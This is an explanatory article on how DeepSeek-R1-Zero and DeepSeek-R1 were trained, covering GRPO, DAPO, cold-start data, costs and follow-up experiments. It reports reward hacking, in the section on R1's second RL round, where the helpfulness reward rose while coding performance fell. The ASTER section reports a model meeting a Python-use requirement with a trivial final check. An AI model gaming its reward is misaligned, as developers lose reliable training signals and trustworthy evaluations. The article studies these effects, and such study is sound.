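DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection and counted ten of them, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", to track how the reasoning changed. The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. However, longer answers have room for more of these words, and the rise in "wait" came at about the same time as the higher length limit.

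In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero on MATH questions and found that answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. They also found self-reflective phrases in the base model's answers, which raises the question of how much of the model's ability was there before RL.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. Its traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, probably because the base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. When DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with conventional instruction training.

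| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Software engineering | 49.6 | 12.2 |

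The gains are in subjects where the training data had checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did far worse than a related, conventionally trained model at following instructions and handling open-ended requests, which the reward did not cover. The low Aider-Polyglot score shows that even within programming, practice on contest problems did not carry over to every kind of task.

### GRPO compared with PPO

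GRPO takes its clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was already in wide use for training language models. The main difference is the baseline. PPO trains a value model alongside the main one and calculates a separate advantage for each token from the value model's predictions and the actual reward. GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of the group.

This saves a lot of memory and computation, since a value model is usually about as large as the model it helps train. DeepSeek also argues that the value model's task is especially hard when the reasoning is long, because the main model may later switch to a different approach.

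PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty differently. PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate larger penalties. DeepSeek suggests this could discourage a model from reasoning at length. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly in the objective.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how strongly the final reward directly affects earlier tokens. At the usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close when DeepSeek raised λ to 1. At 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6 per cent of the reward directly, and the value model's predictions supply the rest. At 1, every token receives the full reward. The result fits DeepSeek's view that the predictions are the weak point, and it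 suggests that GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning. But this was a single test on a fairly small model, run by the company that developed GRPO.

### Length and difficulty biases

Many versions of GRPO calculate the objective token by token and then divide by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu and colleagues showed that this division biases the model towards long wrong answers. In the group with 4 correct answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it has 100 tokens, each token gets −0.0058, but if it has 1,000, each gets −0.00058. Training therefore discourages a long wrong answer less than a short one. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

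*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis and supports it by showing that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers.

It is unclear how much this bias lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. The objective in the DeepSeek-R1 paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, includes the division in its description of GRPO, so the earlier training code may have had it too. Liu and colleagues also found the division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. Some early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero used this software, so the bias may also have lengthened their answers.

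The other bias Liu and colleagues identified comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, the correct answer in a group with one success would have an advantage of +0.94, and each correct answer in a group with eight successes would have +0.50. The division multiplies the first figure by 4.1 and the second by 2.

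Extreme questions still do not dominate training, because most of their advantages are small. The average size is 0.48 in the group with one success and 1.00 in the group with eight, so the hard question has about half the weight of the medium one under GRPO. Without the division, the averages would be 0.12 and 0.50, and the hard question would have about a quarter of the medium one's weight.

Whether the extra weight is harmful depends on how much a developer wants the model to learn from hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 questions and realistic starting difficulties. GRPO moved relatively faster on questions near the extremes of difficulty, and it raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99 per cent. But each simulated question had its own parameter, so the simulation could not show how progress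 on one question might help or harm another in a real language model.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with a reward of 1 or 0. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. Some of the growth in length is therefore a side effect of the formula, although some accompanies real improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

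### DAPO

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to reproduce DeepSeek's RL results on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. Their first GRPO run reached 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 47 per cent DeepSeek had reported. In *DAPO* (2025), they suggest that DeepSeek's paper may have omitted critical details, and they describe an altered algorithm that reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. They released their code and data.

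| Changes, each added to those above it | AIME 2024, average of 32 runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the update | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions with no mix of right and wrong answers | 50 |

The largest single gain came from what the researchers call dynamic sampling. They discarded every question whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong and drew new ones until the batch was full, so every question in an update had both right and wrong answers to compare. This method does not help the model solve the discarded questions, and on very hard material it would discard nearly every question. The gain may also depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes, since they did not test each one alone.

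Two of the changes concern answers that exceed the length limit. Treating them all as wrong can punish sound reasoning that was cut off, so the researchers first excluded these answers from the update. They then added a graduated penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

DAPO changed the clipping because the model's answers to a question had become almost identical. With ε at 0.2, clipping stops a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its rise. The usual limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens, which might lead to a new approach. DAPO raises ε to 0.28 for increases and keeps it at 0.2 for decreases, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of some tokens to zero.

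DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation but drops the KL penalty, because its designers argue that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. It deals with the length bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token counts equally in a long answer and a short one. Its designers also made their 17,000 training problems easier to check by rewriting them to have whole-number answers. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten problem asked for a + b + c.

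### What recent large models use

DeepSeek still used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, with a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pre-training cost. It calculated the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. But its formula still divided by answer length, so DeepSeek made only one of the two changes in Dr. GRPO. It kept the KL penalty as an option and found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics.

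DeepSeek made its other changes to keep long training runs stable. It corrected the KL estimate, because the original version could give enormous weight to tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference model. It also left out wrong answers if the model had changed too much since generating them. In this model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can route the same text through different ones. DeepSeek recorded the routes used during generation and reused them in training, which it found crucial for stability.

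*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change, the replacement of the final round of RL with on-policy distillation. In DeepSeek-V3.2, that round had combined reasoning, agent tasks and general use in one model. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, using SFT and then GRPO, at settings close to those of its earlier models. Different length penalties produced versions that reason at greater or lesser length. In the distillation stage, the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each next token.

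*Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar sequence of SFT, RL training of nine specialists, and on-policy distillation from several teachers. The notes do not name the RL algorithm.

Smaller projects have combined the published corrections. Aryabhata 2's developers trained on two Nvidia H100 processors, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They raised the upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, and excluded cut-off answers from updates. They dropped the KL penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory.

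## How DeepSeek-R1 was built, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and it followed instructions poorly. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it in four stages that alternate between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). It named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

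| Stage | Training material | Starting model | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | Thousands of reasoning traces, mostly reworked from R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Dev1 |
| First RL | Questions with checkable answers | Dev1 | Dev2 |
| Second SFT | About 800,000 examples, most of them written by Dev2 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Dev3 |
| Second RL | Questions with checkable answers, later joined by general requests | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |

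DeepSeek-R1 inherits none of R1-Zero's parameters. R1-Zero contributed only text, by writing the traces from which DeepSeek made most of the cold-start data.

### Making the cold-start data

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which followed the January 2025 preprint, explains how DeepSeek made the cold-start data. The company gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero write several answers to each. It sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which gives more varied answers than a lower setting.

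DeepSeek kept an answer only if it was correct and readable. For mathematics, it used SymPy, a program that manipulates algebraic expressions, to compare the model's answer with the reference. A plain text comparison would reject correct answers written in a different form, such as x(x + 1) instead of x² + x. Other rules filtered out traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

Programming questions needed more preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition websites that do not publish their test cases, so it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate candidate tests. It then ran the tests on solutions people had submitted to the sites. It discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and from the rest it chose tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

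Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then prompted a language model with these examples to rewrite more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted each trace to start by understanding the problem and then reason in detail in the first person, with reflection and checking. DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns.

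DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3, its conventional chat model, to tidy the traces and write a solution after each one. R1-Zero had given only a final answer after its traces. DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to the trace, add no steps or conclusions of its own, and not try to solve the question itself. For trivial questions such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the reasoning, following examples only a few sentences long.

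The reasoning in the cold-start data therefore came mostly from a model trained with RL, while the wording came largely from people and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek has not published how many traces the annotators rewrote by hand.

Lambert puts the size of the set at more than 100,000 samples, but both versions of DeepSeek's paper put it in the thousands. The paper also attributes weak scores after this stage to the set's "limited size", which fits the smaller figure better. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of the model's reasoning traces, that the exact composition of the set remains unknown.

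### Two explanations of its purpose

In the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that cold-start data would prevent an unstable early phase in RL and make the model's output more readable. It also reported that designing the reasoning pattern with human knowledge had led to better performance than R1-Zero's.

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive for the cold-start data "primarily product-driven". DeepSeek explains that users tend to find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like first-person thoughts. The description of the data no longer mentions stability.

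DeepSeek's results give the stability argument only limited support. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps from the base model without any cold-start data, and its accuracy rose throughout. But in early RL experiments with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A cold start might have helped them, but DeepSeek doesn't report testing this.

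*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that RL without a cold start produces unstable training and faults such as mixed languages and repetitive loops. R1-Zero did mix languages, but it also became very good at mathematics, so the description is too strong for a base model of this size. The guide adds that DeepSeek deliberately kept the cold-start dataset small to avoid constraining the reasoning style that RL would later find. DeepSeek's paper does not give that reason, and it treats the small size as a drawback.

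The claim about performance also looked stronger in the preprint, where R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The expanded version reports 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which reduces the gap from 8.8 points to 1.9. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the cold-start data, because DeepSeek-R1 also went through three more stages of training.

DeepSeek acknowledges two drawbacks of the conversational style. Users may trust the model too much, and R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human ways of thinking would restrict. DeepSeek also cautions that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering and are not a sign of human-like intelligence.

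### The first round of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model for two to three passes over the cold-start data to produce Dev1. It then trained Dev1 with GRPO and rule-based rewards, much as it had trained R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping to one language. The maximum answer length stayed at 32,768 tokens throughout.

According to the preprint, this round continued until the model stopped improving on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of steps, but the published computing times suggest a much shorter run than R1-Zero's. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 80 hours on 512 processors, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero on the same processors. At R1-Zero's average pace, 80 hours would allow about 4,200 steps, and the second round of RL used 1,700 of those. The first round therefore probably lasted no more than a few thousand steps.

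### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek next used Dev2, the model from the first round of RL, to generate training data. It sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept the correct ones. When a rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether it was correct, given the question and a reference answer. This let DeepSeek include questions it had left out of the first round of RL. It also discarded traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

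One published example asks for a positive integer n that makes the minimum value of a certain sum a whole number. The trace compares the terms of the sum to the sides of right-angled triangles, then switches to calculus and finds a minimum of √(n⁴ + 289). After the line "Wait, that seems too simplified", it rechecks the steps and eventually reaches n = 12. A conventional written solution follows, without the hesitation.

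The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and similar tasks. DeepSeek took many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data and added software engineering tasks such as repairing programs and building web pages. For some requests, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought to go before the answer, but it wrote none for greetings such as "hello".

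DeepSeek told the model to write these chains of thought in short paragraphs, with a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and to start its reasoning from the user's situation, including needs the user has not stated. Human annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek found that these artificial chains of thought helped the model to interpret requests, for example by drawing attention to the format a user had asked for.

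| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, 92 per cent of them in mathematics and programming examples. The general examples make up 22 per cent of the set by number but only 6 per cent by token count. Nearly every example is one request and one response, which DeepSeek says may limit the model in longer conversations.

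DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on this set instead of continuing from Dev2. Both versions of the paper state this starting point, and Marjanović and colleagues also note that training restarted from the base model. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the second SFT stage as continuing from the model produced by the first RL stage.

DeepSeek discarded the parameters of Dev1 and Dev2, so what those models learned from the cold start and the first round of RL could reach DeepSeek-R1 only through the Dev2-generated examples that DeepSeek kept.

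### The second round and its 400-step limit

The second round of RL lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept most of the earlier settings but lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7, because higher temperatures made the model incoherent at this stage. It used only rule-based rewards for the first 1,300 steps, then added general requests for the last 400 and scored them with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

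To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 a request with two candidate responses and asked which was better. It repeated each comparison four times, with the responses in random order to offset any preference for the one shown first, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the helpfulness model would not just learn to favour long answers. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs. During RL, the helpfulness model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

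Despite these precautions, DeepSeek observed reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The same parameters produce both conversation and code, so training on flawed scores for one can damage the other.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, to give the model less time to exploit the reward model's errors, though this did not correct the errors. If each step still used 32 questions, those steps could cover at most 12,800 of the 66,000 general requests DeepSeek had prepared, or less than a fifth.

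### Scores after each stage

The table gives the scores of R1-Zero, the three intermediate models and DeepSeek-R1. CNMO is China's national mathematics olympiad for high schools. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval both use a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
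| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
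| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1, the model after the cold start, followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics and science. It scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. But Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench. On the benchmark's hard problems, R1-Zero scored 17.1 per cent, Dev1 23.2 per cent and the final model 34.4 per cent.

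Dev1's AIME score of 59.0 per cent is lower than R1-Zero's but far above the 15.6 per cent that the base model scored at the start of R1-Zero's training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces was enough to produce this gain. R1-Zero needed thousands of RL steps to develop the reasoning that Dev1 learned to imitate.

The first round of RL recovered most of the earlier loss in mathematics and further improved programming, but hardly changed the instruction-following score. The second SFT stage brought the largest gain in software engineering, which DeepSeek credits to the new programming examples. It also raised the AIME score to 78.1 per cent, slightly above R1-Zero's. Dev3, the model this stage produced, had not itself been through RL, so imitating a large collection of correct traces was enough to match the models that had.

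The second round of RL added little in mathematics, but it raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the ArenaHard score by 16.7. These gains may exaggerate the improvement people would notice. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses for the helpfulness model, so the judge used in training was much like the one in the test. People also rated the finished model highly on Chatbot Arena, where they vote between two anonymous responses. In late January 2025 it shared first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. That ranking does not show how much the second round of RL contributed.

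DeepSeek-R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on GPQA Diamond and CNMO, finishing 4.3 and 9.3 points lower, respectively. R1-Zero's lead on CNMO probably doesn't come from memorised answers, because the 2024 contest took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024.

The small cold-start set cannot fully explain a gap that remained after 800,000 further examples. Other differences between the two models may have contributed. R1-Zero had more RL and was allowed longer answers towards the end of training. Science made up only 1.3 per cent of the examples in the second SFT stage, but more than a quarter of the reasoning questions that DeepSeek lists for RL. In a separate experiment, the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek has not published a test that separates these possible causes.

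DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as the December 2024 version of o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8 against 79.2 per cent) and lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.7 per cent). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. On AIME 2025, held after DeepSeek-R1 was trained, it averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0. The similar result on new questions suggests that DeepSeek-R1's AIME 2024 score did not depend mainly on having seen the test.

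DeepSeek-R1 still had weaknesses as a general assistant. It scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IF-Eval, and according to the preprint, it was also worse at calling external functions, long conversations, complex role-play and structured output. DeepSeek had applied little RL to software engineering because checking each attempt takes too long.

### What the $294,000 covers

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the training cost for the first time, assuming a rental price of 2 dollars per processor-hour throughout.

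| Item | Processor-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero accounted for more than two-thirds of the total cost. It is included because its traces supplied the cold-start data, but a developer who already had suitable traces could have skipped that expense.

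The largest omission is the base model. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million processor-hours for DeepSeek-V3. At the same rental price, that comes to about $5.6 million, 19 times the cost of the work on R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1.

Even the larger figure covers only the computing for the official training run. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports objections that this figure leaves out salaries, buying and annotating data, failed runs and other research. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for DeepSeek-V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

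The $294,000 figure leaves out the same kinds of expense. DeepSeek first tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 processors, but the table covers only H800 hours. It also omits the annotators' pay and the abandoned experiments with process rewards and tree search. The figure is a reasonable guide to the computing cost of repeating the published recipe on an existing base model, but not to the cost of developing DeepSeek-R1.

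### Peer review and the missing data

*Nature* published the study on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes DeepSeek-R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added technical details, including details about the kinds of data it used and the model's safety.

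The expanded version gives scores for the intermediate models, a breakdown of the 800,000 examples by subject, the training cost and an account of the reward hacking, none of which were in the preprint. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its methods (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

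The referees also asked about the suspicion, reported in January 2025, that DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not added such material on purpose.

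DeepSeek's paper reports an experiment that applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI introduced o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version with conventional instruction training. RL can therefore improve reasoning in a model that could not have been trained on traces from o1, although the result does not show what was in DeepSeek's own data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure whether DeepSeek-R1 was trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works well enough without them.

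Critics have also objected to how little DeepSeek disclosed about where its data came from. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher who had published a critical commentary on the study, criticizes the 83-page supplement for giving the number of questions but not their specific sources, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing the size of its data, the purpose of its synthetic data and the stages of training, but none for disclosing the sources of new human-written data, the annotators' instructions, pay and location, or whether outsiders could reconstruct the data.

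The paper answers part of the complaint. It names Codeforces and AtCoder as sources of programming problems and GitHub as the source of the bug-fixing tasks. The science and logic examples for SFT came from public textbooks and online collections. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek used open datasets and requests from users who had agreed to share them. But most of these descriptions are too general to check a particular source or rebuild the dataset.

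DeepSeek did not respond to Science News's request for comment. In the expanded manuscript, DeepSeek says it is releasing its SFT and RL data to the public, but the placeholder "xxx" appears where the web address should be. DeepSeek also says it uploaded the data as an attachment for the review. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had not published the training data with the paper, so the referees may have had access to data that other researchers did not.

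## What cold-start data contribute to later reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's results do not isolate what the cold start contributed to later RL. Other researchers have since run more controlled tests, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A cold start might supply an output format, enough correct answers for RL to reinforce, habits such as checking work, or a variety of approaches for RL to select from. The tests give some support to each possibility, but in one test the model would have done better with RL alone.

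### Long imitation and a short warm-up

To compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, Luong and colleagues trained one copy of each model with 40 passes of SFT over the training examples and kept its best version. They trained another copy with an SFT warm-up (two passes on most datasets) and then 300 passes of RL. On datasets with numerical answers, a wrong answer still earned a tenth of the full reward if it was a number.

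They also tested two kinds of self-training based on rejection sampling. In the offline version, they had the warmed-up model generate 100 answers to each question and added up to ten different correct ones to the original examples. In the online version, the model kept generating new answers during training. The table gives average accuracy on three collections of mathematics problems, for models reasoning either in ordinary language or by writing a program.

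| Training | CodeLLAMA, language | CodeLLAMA, program | Galactica, language | Galactica, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 64.5 |
| Offline self-training | 55.0 | 71.4 | 53.8 | 66.7 |
| Online self-training | 53.4 | 71.4 | 55.5 | 66.3 |
| Warm-up, then RL | 59.3 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 71.2 |

RL after a warm-up beat long imitation by 4 to 7.5 points. Part of this advantage came from seeing more than one solution to each question, since offline self-training closed a third to a half of the gap. RL also learns from wrong answers, which self-training discards, and this may explain some of the rest.

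These figures measure how much RL improves a model after SFT. To measure how the cold start affects RL, researchers have to run the same RL with and without a cold start, or with different cold starts.

### The output format

Some methods need a format that a model would not produce unprompted. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides long reasoning into rounds. The model reasons for a while and writes a summary, and the next round starts with only the question and that summary. This keeps the text the model has to process at once short, however long it reasons in total.

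For the cold start, about 114,000 ordinary reasoning traces were cut into segments of up to 6,000 tokens. A second model, from the Qwen family, wrote a summary of up to 1,000 tokens after each segment except the last. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME after SFT on this set. Then 1,000 steps of RL raised its score to 50.9 per cent.

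To find out what the model had learned from SFT and from RL, the researchers replaced its summaries with ones written by the Qwen model. After SFT alone, the replacement summaries raised the AIME score to 32.4 per cent. After RL, they lowered it from 50.9 to 48.4 per cent. The differences are small, but the same reversal occurred on two other mathematics tests. This suggests that the model learned where to put summaries during SFT and what to write in them during RL.

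This is because SFT only trains the model to match the example summaries, whether or not they lead to the right answer. RL gives every round the same advantage, based mainly on the final answer, so leaving a necessary fact out of a summary lowers the expected reward.

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses a stricter format called THINC. The model writes a short plan in words and then only Python programs, each of which can use the output of earlier ones. A larger model wrote the examples. The researchers kept 12,200 that reached the correct answer, ran without errors, contained at least three programs and spent less than half their tokens on the plan.

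The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 per cent on five sets of competition problems when only prompted to use Python. SFT lowered this to 48.1 per cent, and RL then raised it to 78.1 per cent. Hwang and colleagues conclude that SFT establishes the format and RL produces the gains. However, the comparison does not include RL applied directly to the prompted model, so it does not show that SFT was necessary.

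A prompt can be enough for a simpler format. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to questions about videos with a quick answer, then reasoning about it, then a reviewed answer. They described this format in the prompt and went straight to RL.

### Enough correct answers to reinforce

GRPO gives a model no signal about correctness on questions it never answers correctly, so a weak model needs some way to produce its first correct answers. DeepSeek's cold start could provide this, since the cold-started model, Dev1, scored far above the base model on AIME before any RL.

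Many of the 2026 experiments start from models that can already solve some problems without a cold start. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the same model as Hwang and colleagues, to use a Python interpreter while solving mathematics problems. Before training, they tested the model on the problems in two cold-start sets, and it was right on at least three-quarters of its attempts for about nine in ten of them. A cold start can do little to give such a model its first successes, and SFT made this one less accurate.

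Yan and colleagues tested RL with and without a cold start, using ordinary one-pass reasoning instead of their rounds. With a cold start, the reward rose steadily. Without one, reward and accuracy rose for about half the run and then fell sharply, while the model's output became increasingly random. A second run with the same settings collapsed the same way.

They attribute the collapse to sparse and noisy rewards, because a model without a cold start seldom produces well-formed answers. That would explain a poor start, but this model improved for half the run before it collapsed. The collapse looks more like the general instability of long RL runs, which developers also try to prevent by changing the algorithm. R1-Zero, trained from a much larger base model, did not collapse.

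Yan and colleagues do not say which model they used for this test. Their main experiments used two models, a plain base model and one that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The result is good evidence that a cold start can stabilise training, but it does not show which models need one.

### Habits that RL strengthens

Zhang and colleagues wanted their model to use Python throughout its reasoning, but RL often led it to work out the answer in words and run a short program at the end to confirm it. They compared five starting points for the same model.

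| Start | Examples | Behaviour during RL |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | None | Few uses of Python |
| No cold start, with a reward only for correct answers that used Python | None | More use at first, often followed by a return to brief checks |
| ReTool examples | Written reasoning with calculations turned into code, mostly one or two uses | Use rose and then fell, and accuracy soon levelled off |
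| DemyAgent examples | Solutions by a model specialised in code, mostly one or two uses | About four uses per problem, with limited accuracy |
| ASTER examples | 45,000 solutions, including many with frequent use | Frequent use throughout, with the highest accuracy |

Cold-start training on the ReTool and DemyAgent examples gave no better accuracy than RL with no cold start. Requiring Python use in the reward did not make the model use Python routinely either, since a trivial check at the end satisfied the requirement.

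The three sets of examples came from different models and differed in more than their use of Python. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with subsets of their own data. They cold-started the model on 22,000 solutions with at most one use of Python, 37,000 with at most five, 4,000 with at least nine, or the full 45,000, and then ran the same RL.

The 4,000 solutions with at least nine uses of Python led to the highest accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The full set came second, followed by the subset with at most five uses and then the one with at most one. During RL, the models' use of Python stayed close to the pattern in their examples.

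The smallest set therefore gave the best result, so the amount of data is an unlikely explanation. Difficulty is harder to rule out, because solutions with nine or more uses may come from harder problems, and Zhang and colleagues report checking difficulty only for whole datasets. They also present both comparisons as training curves, without final scores, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

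A model can also learn behaviour that its cold-start examples do not show. Hwang and colleagues removed every example in which a program failed, so their cold-start data contained no recoveries from errors. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer 42.9 per cent of the time when its first program failed. RL raised this rate by more than 20 percentage points. After three failures in a row, the final model recovered in about two-thirds of cases.

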